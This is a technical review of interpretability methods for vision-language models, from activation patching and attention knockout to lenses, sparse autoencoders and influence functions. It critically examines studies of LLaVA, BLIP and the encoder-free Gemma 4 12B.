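1. In the clean run, the model gets the photograph of the red cup and the question about its colour. The program stores the vector at every position in every layer. "Red" has a probability of 0.9.
2. In the corrupted run, the cup is green and the question stays the same. "Red" drops to 0.1.
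3. In the patched run, the model gets the green cup again, but after layer 10 the program replaces the vector at the word "cup" with the one from the clean run. The later layers continue from there, and "red" rises to 0.5.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

$$\Gamma=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.5 .$$

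Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which positions carry the colour information at each layer. If patching the image tokens that cover the cup restores "red" at layer 2 but not at layer 20, then the answer stops depending on those tokens somewhere between the two layers.

Attention knockout cuts connections instead of replacing vectors:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of its answer, say 0.9.
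2. Choose a source (the cup's image tokens), a target (the words of the question) and a few neighbouring layers.
3. In those layers, set the mask to −∞ wherever a target token would attend to a source token. The softmax turns this into a weight of zero, and the other weights in the row grow to fill the gap.
4. Record the new probability of the same answer. If it is 0.36, the change is (0.36 − 0.9)/0.9, or −60%.

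Patching tests whether a vector is enough to restore an answer, and knockout tests whether a connection is necessary. The results can differ. For example, if colour information reaches the answer by two routes, blocking only one may not change the answer.

Knockout can also disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the cup. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, point out that a head with no image input is in a state that never occurs in normal use, so they replace the image's contribution with an average instead of zero. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) also uses averages, but for the whole stream of image or text vectors.

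### Noise or a second photograph

The corrupted run needs a photograph that changes the answer. Palit and colleagues used noise in what they describe as the first tool of this kind for a vision-and-language model. They studied BLIP, which has an image encoder, a question encoder that draws on the image by cross-attention, and a decoder that writes the answer. They multiplied BLIP's 577 image vectors by random noise, then restored one clean vector at a time. They used questions about colour because BLIP got 80% of those right.

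On average over 200 examples, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three decoder layers restored much of the answer. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process image and language separately until the end, or that the last layers may override what came before.

A third interpretation seems at least as likely. Each layer of the question encoder draws on the image again, so if the program restores the vector for "colour" at layer 5, the later layers mix the noisy image back in. If the program restores it at the last layer, no later layer can undo the change.

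Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs in one respect, such as a goat instead of a puppy lying on grass. The model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat". To corrupt the text, they swapped both answer options for wrong ones of the same length.

With these pairs, BLIP's middle feed-forward layers mattered, while noise again identified only the last layer as important. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this as evidence against using noise, partly because earlier work on language models had found middle layers important. That argument is slightly circular. Better support comes from a variant in which an image generator edited the clean photograph, for example by moving a man from sand to a chair. This variant gave nearly the same pattern as the ready-made pairs.

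The images of the puppy and the goat may also differ in lighting and background. Golovanevsky and colleagues rely on evidence that visual encoders are robust to such differences. An encoder-free model can't filter them out before the shared layers, which receive every changed pixel directly. For ViLT or Gemma 4 12B, editing the image to turn the same cup green would therefore be safer than using a photograph of another cup.

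### From the image to the answer in LLaVA

In 2025, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used attention knockout on four LLaVA-family models in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took six types of question from GQA, about 920 examples of each, and kept only those that the model being tested answered correctly. For each layer, they applied the knockout to a window of nine layers around it. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers.

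| Blocked connection | Change in the answer's probability | Where |
|---|---|---|
| From image to question, first drop | About −60% on average | Layers 0 to 4 |
| From image to question, second drop | About −21% on average for four question types, less for two | Around layer 10 |
| From question to last position | Up to about −30% | Middle layers |
| From image to last position | Almost none for most question types | – |

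The model generates its answer from the last position. In LLaVA, most of the image information needed for the answer moves first to the question's words and then to the last position.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked the image tokens that show the relevant objects separately from the other image tokens. Blocking the other tokens caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object tokens caused most of the second. The researchers conclude that the question's words first receive general information about the picture and later receive details of the relevant object. In the cup example, the word "cup" would receive something like "a table with things on it" in the first layers and "red" around layer 10.

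The order of the two stages is more certain than their boundaries. A window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, and one centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, so the two overlap at layers 6 to 8. Describing the content as a "general impression" is also a guess. CLIP has already mixed information among the patches, so the tokens outside the cup, which usually outnumber those on it, may hold some information about its colour.

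Gemma 4 12B can't use this route in its standard layout, which puts the question before the image. Information from the image has to go directly to positions after the image, such as the end-of-image marker or the last position. Putting the image before the question makes LLaVA's route possible again, so the path we find by intervening may depend on the prompt.

### Other models and other tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of one token. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, extended the method to captions and long chains of reasoning. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens, so small changes pile up. If blocking a connection lowers each of 125 tokens by 5%, the product falls by 99.8%. Saporita and colleagues therefore take the L-th root for an answer of L tokens before comparing:

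$$\Delta=\frac{\hat p^{\,1/L}-p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}}\times 100 .$$

Here p is the probability of the answer in the normal run and p̂ is its probability with the connection blocked. For the 125 tokens, Δ is −5%.

They compared three models, all with visual encoders. In LLaVA-1.5, information moved from the image to the text in two stages, starting in the earliest layers, as Zhang and colleagues had found. LLaMA 3.2-Vision, which uses cross-attention, had a single stage that began at the first cross-attention layers. Qwen2.5-VL also had one stage, but only in the middle layers. Models that put image and text in one sequence can therefore combine them at quite different depths.

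The results also depended on the task. When the models read text in photographs or wrote captions, the last position also took information directly from the image. When they answered questions about charts step by step, they drew on the image throughout the reasoning, but the final answer came mostly from the reasoning already written. For LLaMA 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, blocking the text's access to the image at that point had little effect. An attribution of the final answer alone would then credit the reasoning text, even though the facts in it came from the chart.

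Their results for single words need more caution. Blocking the image lowered the probability of "examine" in LLaMA 3.2-Vision's chart answers by 77% and the probability of "of" by 3%. Saporita and colleagues call words like "examine" visually grounded, but "examine" doesn't describe anything visible in a chart. Its probability may have dropped simply because a model that can't find a chart starts its answer differently.

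*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used patching and found two routes. Information about an object's identity moved directly from the image tokens to the last position, and patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. Information about spatial relations moved into the text tokens at intermediate layers, after which patching the image tokens no longer changed the answer. The direct route for object identity doesn't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which that route hardly mattered even for questions like "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" The two studies used different interventions and prompts, and a general account of where image and text information combine seems out of reach for now.

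Visual tokens from an encoder may also need little further processing in the shared layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) tested this on the 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 by copying vectors from early layers into the last four of its 42 layers. Copying text vectors from layers 2 to 6 lowered the measured logit (the model's score before the softmax) by 16.7, while copying image vectors from early or middle layers raised it by about 3.5. The test used only 82 images. In Gemma 4 12B, an image vector at layer 2 has had almost no processing, so the same experiment should damage the answer. The result would measure fairly directly how much recognition the shared layers do.

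### Single attention heads

To find out which attention heads move image information, Kim and colleagues (not the team that built ViLT) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and blocked the image in one head at a time. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. The transfer is spread over many heads, and others can compensate when one is blocked.

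They therefore switched off random groups of heads many times and fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's score from the heads that remain:

$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b .$$

Each entry of x is 1 for an intact head and 0 for a blocked one, and θ holds the heads' contributions. The fit explained at least 77% of the variance on average in every model. A head's contribution didn't necessarily match its attention to the image, which is another reason to distrust raw attention maps. Removing an answer took many more heads than restoring one, so the models seem to have spare routes. A knockout with no effect may only mean that a spare route took over.

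Kim and colleagues found that the answer depended on some of the object's tokens and on a few background tokens. When a model has a visual encoder, it is hard to tell what a background token contributes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of Gemma 3, therefore runs attention rollout through the encoder's last layers to link each of the 256 visual tokens to regions of the image. Gemma 4 12B doesn't need this step at its input, because each token there comes from one known square of the image.

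Studies disagree about whether self-attention heads link words to the right part of the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues found a cross-attention head in BLIP that links a noun to its region, but nothing similar among LLaVA's most important heads, which mainly reduced attention to sinks among the image tokens. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for heads that find the region a text refers to and located a small set. When they masked these heads, attention moved away from the object and the model drew its box in the wrong place. On questions about images, masking the heads led to fluent answers that didn't match the picture.

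The search method may explain the disagreement. A head that finds the cup works the same way whether the cup is red or green, so patching between the two photographs could easily miss it.

### Implicit encoders in Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small

BLIP, LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and PaliGemma 2 all have visual encoders. Harwath and colleagues directly tested two models without one, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small. They suspected that the early layers of these models work as an implicit encoder, processing the image nearly independently of the text even though the architecture lets the two interact.

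If so, the vectors at the image positions should be the same in early layers whatever text accompanies the image. Harwath and colleagues took 797 photographs and ran Gemma 4 12B on each with blank text, with its own caption, and with 60 captions of other photographs. To compare the vectors, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, with the vectors from one condition as the rows of X and those from the other as the rows of Y, both after subtracting the average row,

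$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the items resemble and differ from one another in the same way in both conditions, and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Rotating all the vectors together or rescaling them doesn't affect it.

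In Gemma 4 12B, CKA for the image tokens stayed close to 1 until layer 12 of 48 and then dropped rapidly. In Inkling-Small, the image tokens were almost unaffected until layer 10 of 42, and only slightly affected after that.

Both models also accept sound, and the results for speech were similar. Harwath and colleagues changed the instruction or the picture that accompanied 1,000 recordings. In Gemma 4 12B, CKA for the audio tokens stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12. In Inkling-Small, it stayed very high until the last layer, where it dropped sharply.

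### What CKA can miss

A CKA near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the vectors vary in only two directions, and the second has a tenth of the variance of the first. Now suppose a new text replaces everything in the second direction with unrelated values. CKA becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+0.1^2}\approx 0.99 .$$

If the cup's colour sat in that second direction, the text could have erased it while the score barely moved.

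Subtracting the average row hides another kind of change. If the instruction "transcribe this recording" added the same vector to every audio token, CKA would be exactly 1, even though that vector could affect how later layers process the sound. The speech test seems to have used the same instructions for all recordings, so this could have happened there.

In the CKA test on images, Harwath and colleagues averaged the image vectors for the captions of other photographs over all 60 runs before computing CKA. Averaging cancels much of any one caption's effect, so the comparison between blank text and the photograph's own caption is stronger evidence. The test also didn't include questions. Unlike a caption, a question such as "What colour is the cup?" requests specific information, which could lead the model to treat the cup's patches differently.

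### Encoding each input alone

The second experiment includes questions and measures answers instead of similarity. OmniBench has 1,142 examples, each with a photograph, a recording and a question that should require both. Harwath and colleagues ran the model three times, once for each input, with padding in place of the other two so that every token kept its position. They took the vectors after layer L from all three runs, joined them in the usual order, and ran the remaining layers on the result. This is a form of activation patching in which each patch comes from a run that contained only one of the inputs.

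| | Gemma 4 12B | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all inputs together from the start | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Accuracy with merging up to layer 12 | About the same | About the same |
| Lowest accuracy with later merging | About 25%, which is chance | About 37% |

On average, the model answers just as well when its first 12 layers process the photograph without the question. For Gemma 4 12B, this cutoff matches the layer where CKA begins to fall.

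The experiment shows that early exchange between the inputs is unnecessary for this accuracy, though it may still take place in a normal run. If the question normally affects the cup's patches at layer 5, later layers may be able to compensate when that effect is removed, as with the spare heads in LLaVA.

Average accuracy can also hide changes to individual answers. If separate encoding made 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the average would stay the same even though 100 answers had changed. Gemma 4 12B is only 15 points above chance, and with 1,142 questions a difference of a point or two is hard to distinguish from noise. Attribution is usually about one answer, so the number of changed answers would be more useful than the average.

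Inkling-Small seems to keep most of its combined information in the boundary tokens, the markers between one input and the next. Harwath and colleagues compared vectors from joint and separate encoding and found that the image, audio and question tokens stayed similar throughout, while the boundary tokens diverged sharply after layer 12. They use this to explain why accuracy falls if the inputs merge after layer 12, even though the image and audio vectors barely respond to context in any layer before the last.

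This is a case where CKA on the image tokens misses a change that matters. A heat map that colours only the patches also leaves out the marker after the photograph. If that marker holds "the question is about colour, and the cup is red", it should get much of the credit in the later layers.

The 37% that remains in Inkling-Small is hard to interpret without a score for the question alone. The late layers may still combine the inputs, or the model may be guessing from the wording of the questions and options.

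### How good the implicit encoder is

Early layers can keep the image apart from the text without being a good encoder, so Harwath and colleagues tested the frozen image vectors of Gemma 4 12B on ten image-only tasks, eight of classification and two of clustering. Layer 10 did best among the first 12. The table compares it with two ordinary encoders, one of which, DINOv2, learned from images without text.

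| Task | Gemma 4 12B, layer 10 | SigLIP 2 base | DINOv2 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 83.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Tissue samples (PatchCamelyon) | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Textures (DTD) | 71.9 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48.1 | 80.8 | 53.5 |
| Breeds of pets (OxfordPets) | 53.7 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |

The early layers do about as well as the encoders on satellite images and tissue samples but much worse on breeds, even though the first 12 layers contain 2.73 billion parameters, many more than either encoder. The 48-pixel patches may lose fine detail. Or Gemma 4 12B may finish recognising objects after layer 12, when the text has begun to influence the image vectors. In that case the implicit encoder would be only the first part of the visual processing, and no single layer would separate visual processing from text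 processing.

The evidence for a self-contained encoder is stronger for sound. The audio vectors of Gemma 4 12B closely matched the energy at each pitch by layer 3 and the identity of words by layer 9. Information about the meaning of whole sentences grew from layer 10, shortly before the inputs begin to mix. Harwath and colleagues trained small networks to imitate the first 12 layers on audio alone, and one with about 7% of the parameters did nearly as well on speech tasks. They didn't repeat this experiment for images.

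### What the two models leave open

An implicit encoder would make attribution in Gemma 4 12B more like attribution in LLaVA, because the patches have exchanged information by layer 12. But a researcher could treat layer 12 as an approximate boundary and check whether the cup's colour is present there before looking at how the later layers use it.

The architecture may partly explain the boundary. Most of Gemma 4 12B's layers use local attention, so patches far from the text can attend to it directly only in the unrestricted layers, and only two of the first 12 layers are unrestricted. Inkling-Small has the same ratio of local to unrestricted layers, so the two models provide less independent evidence than one would expect from models with different makers. A model with unrestricted attention in every layer might mix its inputs in earlier layers.

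ViLT is such a model, though it has only 12 layers. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* found an early visual stage, which suggests that other encoder-free models may behave similarly, but the study measured only how far the vectors moved. A simple attention knockout test on ViLT would block all attention between words and patches in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, and record whether the answer to each question changes. If most answers stayed the same with the first six layers blocked, ViLT would have an implicit encoder too. If most changed after one or two, Harwath and colleagues' result would not apply to ViLT, which began this line of models.

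## Reading the content of visual tokens

Interventions can show that the vector at one of the cup's patches mattered for the answer "red", but not what it contained. It might have held the colour, the kind of object, or both. Researchers have several methods for translating such vectors into words or concepts, nearly all developed on models with a visual encoder.

### Why a visual token has no dictionary entry

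The embedding of "cup" is a numbered row in a table, so anyone can recover the word by finding the matching row. A connector or a patch projection instead computes a visual token from continuous values, so the token almost never equals any row. Chameleon's image tokens are numbered, but each number stands for a piece of an image and has no written definition.

The embedding lens ranks all the words in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and a visual token. It works best if the connector has learned to imitate word embeddings, which only some models' connectors do.

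### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the matrix W that normally turns a language model's final vector into word scores and applies it to the vector h at any position i and in any layer ℓ:

$$s=W\,h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

The words with the highest scores serve as the translation. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* applied the method to LLaVA in 2024 and found that the visual tokens increasingly resemble language in deeper layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a photographed plate, whose tokens decode to nothing useful in the early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. These words are the same for any question because the image comes before the question under a causal mask.

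The matrix fits vectors from the last layer, so a failure in an early layer may come from the lens and not from the token. The matrix also predicts the next word, so it may not name what the token shows. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tried the logit lens on pictures of written text. Where a picture showed the word "couch", the lens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

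### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues compare visual tokens with words that a language model has already processed as part of a sentence. Their method, LatentLens, works like this:

1. Run about three million image captions through the language model and store the vector of each word at eight different layers, keeping at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry at each layer.
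2. Take the vector of a visual token from any layer.
3. Find the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, from whichever layer they come.
4. Return the words they belong to, along with their sentences.

A patch on a church tower might return "clocks", from the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 judged the top five words for each token, using the image with the region around that token marked. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something visible in that region, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image. Its judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples (Cohen's κ of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

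The team tested 15 models. They built nine by pairing each of three language models with each of three encoders and training only the connector. The other six were released models. The table gives the share of interpretable visual tokens, averaged over all models and layers.

| Method | Interpretable visual tokens |
|---|---|
| LatentLens | 68% |
| Embedding lens | 32% |
| Logit lens | 24% |

Among the released models, the share for LatentLens ranged from 33% to 86%, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B it was between 55% and 62%. Even DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, gave tokens about as interpretable as those from encoders trained with captions.

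The 68% includes tokens whose word describes something elsewhere in the picture, so the share that describe their own patch may be lower. This matters for attribution. If a token on the tablecloth decodes to "cup", it counts as interpretable, but a heat map that highlights it marks the wrong pixels. The captions may also favor LatentLens. They mostly name visible things, while a vocabulary contains many word fragments and punctuation marks, so even a random caption word would probably fit a picture more often than a random vocabulary entry. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the judgments.

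LatentLens also shows which layer of the language model a visual token resembles most. In most of the models, visual tokens at the input unexpectedly resembled words from the middle layers more than words at the input. With the language model OLMo and the encoder SigLIP, the closest matches for input tokens came mostly from layer 8. With Qwen2 and the same encoder, the closest matches came from layer 16 for visual tokens at every depth. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six released models showed it too.

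By its middle layers, a language model represents what a word means in its sentence. An encoder's output therefore seems to enter the language model at a comparable stage of processing. This also helps explain why copying image vectors from early layers of PaliGemma 2 into late ones did no harm. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the decoded content affects the models' answers.

### Sink tokens and dead tokens

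Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, asked how many visual tokens carry anything about the picture at all. They grouped the tokens that enter the language model by similarity and found three kinds:

- Sink tokens are nearly the same for every image. Some attract a lot of attention in the language model, and others have unusually large vectors in the encoder.
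- Dead tokens are also nearly the same for every image, but text hardly attends to them. They make up about 30% of the total.
- Alive tokens, the remaining 60% or so, differ from image to image and lie close to the word embeddings.

Results from removing tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B support the division into sink, dead and alive tokens. The average score over a set of benchmarks was 52.8 with all sink tokens removed, against 52.7 for the full model. It rose to 53.7 with all dead tokens removed, and fell to 50.1 with the same number of alive tokens removed. The gain from removing dead tokens came almost entirely from tasks where the model has to locate an object from a description.

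An alive token can hold several facts. Fan and colleagues drew single objects small enough to fit in one patch and asked the model what they were, what colour they were and how many there were. The model recognised six objects, and for five of them it also got the colour and number right. In a related test with letters on a coloured background, when the model got the letters' colour wrong, it tended to name the background's colour. A model that answers "red" could therefore have taken the colour from the napkin under the cup, even when the decisive token lies on the cup.

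Fan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with LatentLens on how often a token names its object. Of the tokens inside hand-drawn boxes around objects, only about 2% matched the object's label at the input, and about 10% after layer 7. However, Fan and colleagues used an embedding lens and required the exact label among its top five words, so a token that returned "mug" for a cup would fail their test but pass the LatentLens one. The two papers agree better on the total number of uninformative tokens. If 40% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens carry no information about the image, a lens should fail on about that many, and LatentLens fails on 38% to 45%. Neither paper checks whether these are the same tokens.

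### Artefact tokens and what they do to a heat map

Vision transformers had similar tokens before anyone connected them to language models. These tokens have abnormally large vectors and draw attention from across the image. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) counts about two or three per image and uses "artefact tokens" for others that can take over the same role. According to *SinkPruner* (2026), the large vectors occur mostly in repetitive areas without objects, such as a bare wall. *RefAM* (2025) lists half a dozen names for the phenomenon in different kinds of models. It also describes the best-known remedy, from 2024, which was to retrain the vision transformer with extra learned tokens, called registers, that collect global information in place of the patches.

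Researchers disagree about what these tokens contain. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) cites work reporting that sinks from the vision transformer hold coarse information about the whole image. Fan and colleagues dispute this. They averaged the encoder's sink tokens within each of 1,000 images, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images.

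That figure is inconclusive because, as with CKA, one large shared component can hide a smaller one that describes the picture. The removal test shows that LLaVA-1.5 can do without the sink tokens on these benchmarks, but they might still hold information that other tokens duplicate.

Suppose a heat map shows how strongly the answer position attends to each part of the cup photograph. A sink on the bare wall behind the table will be bright even when the question is about the napkin, because visual sinks attract attention whether or not they are relevant to the prompt (*Attention Sink in Transformers*, 2026). In the model that *SAGE* (2026) examined, the early and final layers attended to almost the same regions for three different prompts, and attention changed with the question only in the middle layers. A map of the last layer would therefore be a poor guide to what mattered to the answer.

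*VisiPruner* (2025) found that visual sinks have unusually small value vectors, so a bright sink may also contribute very little. When *VisiPruner* removed the visual sinks in one example, text sinks in the system prompt took over 0.051 of the 0.053 attention freed, which suggests that the visual sinks had been absorbing spare attention.

Chefer's rules should suffer less from this than raw attention or rollout, because they multiply each weight by its gradient. If g is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to what attention delivers to position i, then

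$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}=g_i\cdot v_j,$$

so a tiny value vector v gives a tiny credit. No similar correction exists for dead tokens, which do the opposite damage. If three of the eight tokens on the cup are dead, the map has three dark holes in the cup. The pixels there may still have mattered, because the encoder could have passed their content to neighbouring tokens before the positions went dead. In CLIP, the dead tokens separate from the others only around layer 21, after many rounds of mixing.

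### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A lens can only return words, but some of what a vector holds may have no single word, and several facts may overlap in the same 2,560 or 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's stored vectors, is meant to separate these facts. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. As *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) explains, the dictionary can have from twice to more than 100 times as many features as the vector has numbers.

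$$f=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e)\bigr),\qquad \hat y=W_d f+b_d .$$

The first step computes how active each feature is and keeps only the k strongest. The second adds up their directions, which are the columns of the matrix W_d. Training makes the output ŷ as close as possible to the original vector x. Ideally, the cup would activate one feature for red things and another for drinking vessels. The features have no names, so people have to guess what each one means from the inputs that activate it.

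A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. Its features therefore describe what a layer does to a vector rather than what the vector contains. With transcoders in every layer, researchers can follow a chain of features from an image patch to a word in the answer.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained both kinds on Gemma 3 4B, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. Both reproduced their targets about equally well, leaving around 5% of the variance unexplained. To score a patch for a word in a caption, the team added up, over all features i and layers ℓ,

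$$S=\sum_{\ell,i} f_i^{(\ell)}\,\bigl(d_i^{(\ell)}\cdot\nabla_{h^{(\ell)}}\,y\bigr).$$

A feature gets more weight when it is very active (f) and when moving along its direction d would raise the word's score y. The team then set the ten highest-scoring patches to zero. In their examples, zeroing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more than zeroing the autoencoder's, and the transcoder's patches matched the word better. They give no average over many captions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

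Damianos and colleagues also paired unrelated photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches then changed almost nothing, which they take as evidence that the method doesn't find visual relevance where there is none. But if the model ignores the photograph, removing any ten patches will change nothing. The traced chains are better evidence, since they had hardly any links from the image to the answer.

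In their last experiment, the team tried to predict hallucinations, which are answers that the image doesn't support. They computed five numbers from the feature chains behind 150 answers, such as how far apart the linked tokens were. GPT-5 had labeled 100 of these answers as hallucinations. A simple classifier using the five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would give 0.5. Their random baseline got 0.55, which shows how noisy the estimate is with so few answers. The signal is probably real but weak, and it might partly reflect something trivial, because the most influential number was the distance between tokens, which could depend on the length of the prompt and the answer.

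In an average layer, four of the 40,960 features fired for only one word, about half fired for between 21 and 100 words, and 45 fired for all 2,413 words in the test. One word per feature is a strict standard, because a good feature for red should also fire for "crimson". But a feature that fires for every word doesn't help identify a particular object, such as a cup.

### From an answer back to the training data

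If a model says "red" without good evidence in the photograph, the cause may lie in its training examples. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, present a method called MOSAIC that links the two. It estimates how much a training example z contributed to an answer z⋆ with an influence function:

$$I(z\to z_\star)=-\,g_\star^{\top}C^{-1}g .$$

The two g terms are gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, one for the training example and one for the answer. C approximates how the loss curves as the weights change. A negative value means that counting the example more heavily in training would have lowered the loss on the answer.

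MOSAIC then divides this influence among the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on image and text tokens together. Extra terms in the training objective push each feature to fire on a few connected regions of the image and to respond to both a phrase and the region that shows it. This links the answer to a training example, then to a feature, and then to a phrase or image patch in that example. In one case, the model described a bottle of cough medicine, and these links led to training images of medicine and similar containers.

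Yao and colleagues found that removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers on GQA, while removing the 256 most active ones changed 8.3%. Keeping only the 64 most influential features preserved the answer in 75.0% of cases, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active. The influential features clearly matter, but the comparison favors the influence ranking because only influence takes the answer into account. Chefer's rules outperform rollout for the same reason. A ranking that multiplied each feature's activity by its gradient would have been a stronger baseline.

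When the team removed the image, the ranking of the features stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80, but the ranking of the training examples nearly reversed, with correlations of −0.56 to −0.80. They conclude that the image changes which training examples support an answer. If the image merely made different examples influential, though, one would expect correlations near zero. A near reversal in all six settings suggests that a systematic effect in the estimate may also contribute. The team hasn't yet checked the influence scores thoroughly against models retrained without the examples in question, which would be the most direct test.

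### What carries over to raw patches

LatentLens, the counts of sink and dead tokens, the transcoders and MOSAIC all depend on the output of a pretrained encoder. Yao and colleagues used a Gemma 4 model, but it was the small E2B, which has an encoder.

| Finding | Models | With raw patches |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens resemble middle-layer words | 15 with encoders | Very unlikely at the input |
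| About 40% of input tokens are the same for every image | LLaVA-1.5 and others with encoders | Impossible at the input, except for blank patches |
| Feature chains from patches to words | Gemma 3 4B | Untested; the first links would start from known pixels |
| Shared image-text features | Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemma 4 E2B | Untested; probably only in later layers |

Krojer and colleagues found that a connector can be a single matrix and still produce readable tokens. Gemma 4 12B also uses a single matrix in that position, but applies it directly to pixels, and a weighted sum of pixel values can't represent a concept such as "clocks". Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026) found in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* that the visual tokens of Gemma 4 and Fuyu-8B keep enough local detail to recover readable text from them, while those of models with encoders don't. The input tokens of an encoder-free model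 therefore keep more visual detail than those of a model with an encoder, but carry less information about what the image means.

LLaVA can answer general questions without its visual tokens exchanging information in the language model, but an encoder-free model needs this exchange. Fan and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 without it. The score on general questions stayed at 58.7, although the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. In an encoder-free model, the patches have no other place to exchange information, so without this step the model could hardly recognise a cup that covers several of them.

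In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) make the closest attempt to read visual content in encoder-free models. They took images of 31 concepts, such as a cow or a siren, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to name the concept from the average of all the visual tokens. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Model | Encoder | Accuracy at the input | Highest accuracy | Layer |
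|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 8.4% | 95.5% | 21 |
| EVE | No | 23.5% | 92.6% | 23 |
| Fuyu-8B | No | 9.7% | 91.3% | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 94.2% | – | – |

The shared layers of all three encoder-free models thus build up content that Qwen3-VL receives from its encoder. But averaging the tokens exaggerates this difference at the input. Averaging linear projections of patches gives the same result as projecting the average patch, so the classifier for Gemma 4 12B received only the projection of one blurred 48-pixel square. An encoder's tokens lose less when averaged because they already hold information about the whole picture.

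Gemma 4 12B's accuracy peaks at layer 21, nine layers after the point where Harwath and colleagues saw text begin to affect the image vectors. This could mean that the model finishes recognising objects only after text and image information have started to mix, although accuracy could have levelled off well before its peak.

Ogata and Nakashima also measured when the visual tokens stop mattering. They asked Gemma 4 12B "Is this alive?" and added strong noise to all the visual tokens after one layer at a time. With noise at any layer up to 22, accuracy fell to about 64.5%, the score from always giving the more common answer. From layer 24 on, the noise made almost no difference because other positions already held the information needed to answer.

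The image vectors were also most similar to text just before that point. Ogata and Nakashima compared the 20 main directions in which image vectors vary with the 20 main directions for text. The overlap, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.06 at the input, no higher than for random directions. It peaked at 0.53 in layer 19 and then fell.

These results suggest using a lens on Gemma 4 12B at layers 18 to 22. At earlier layers, the visual tokens may not resemble words enough to decode, and anything decoded after layer 24 has probably stopped affecting the answer, at least for a question this simple. In most of the models that Krojer and colleagues tested, the logit lens works best near the last layer, which would be too late here.

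None of these experiments decodes individual patches. Ogata and Nakashima's averages can show that a picture contains a cow but not which patches carry that information, and Harwath and colleagues also classified whole images. Both methods need labelled examples, so they can find only concepts chosen in advance. Running LatentLens on Gemma 4 12B would need no new training, only a store of caption words from the same model. Gemma's standard layout puts the question before the image, so the decoded words could change with the question. To test this, one could ask about the cup's colour and then its shape, and check whether the same patch's decoded word changes from "red" to "round".
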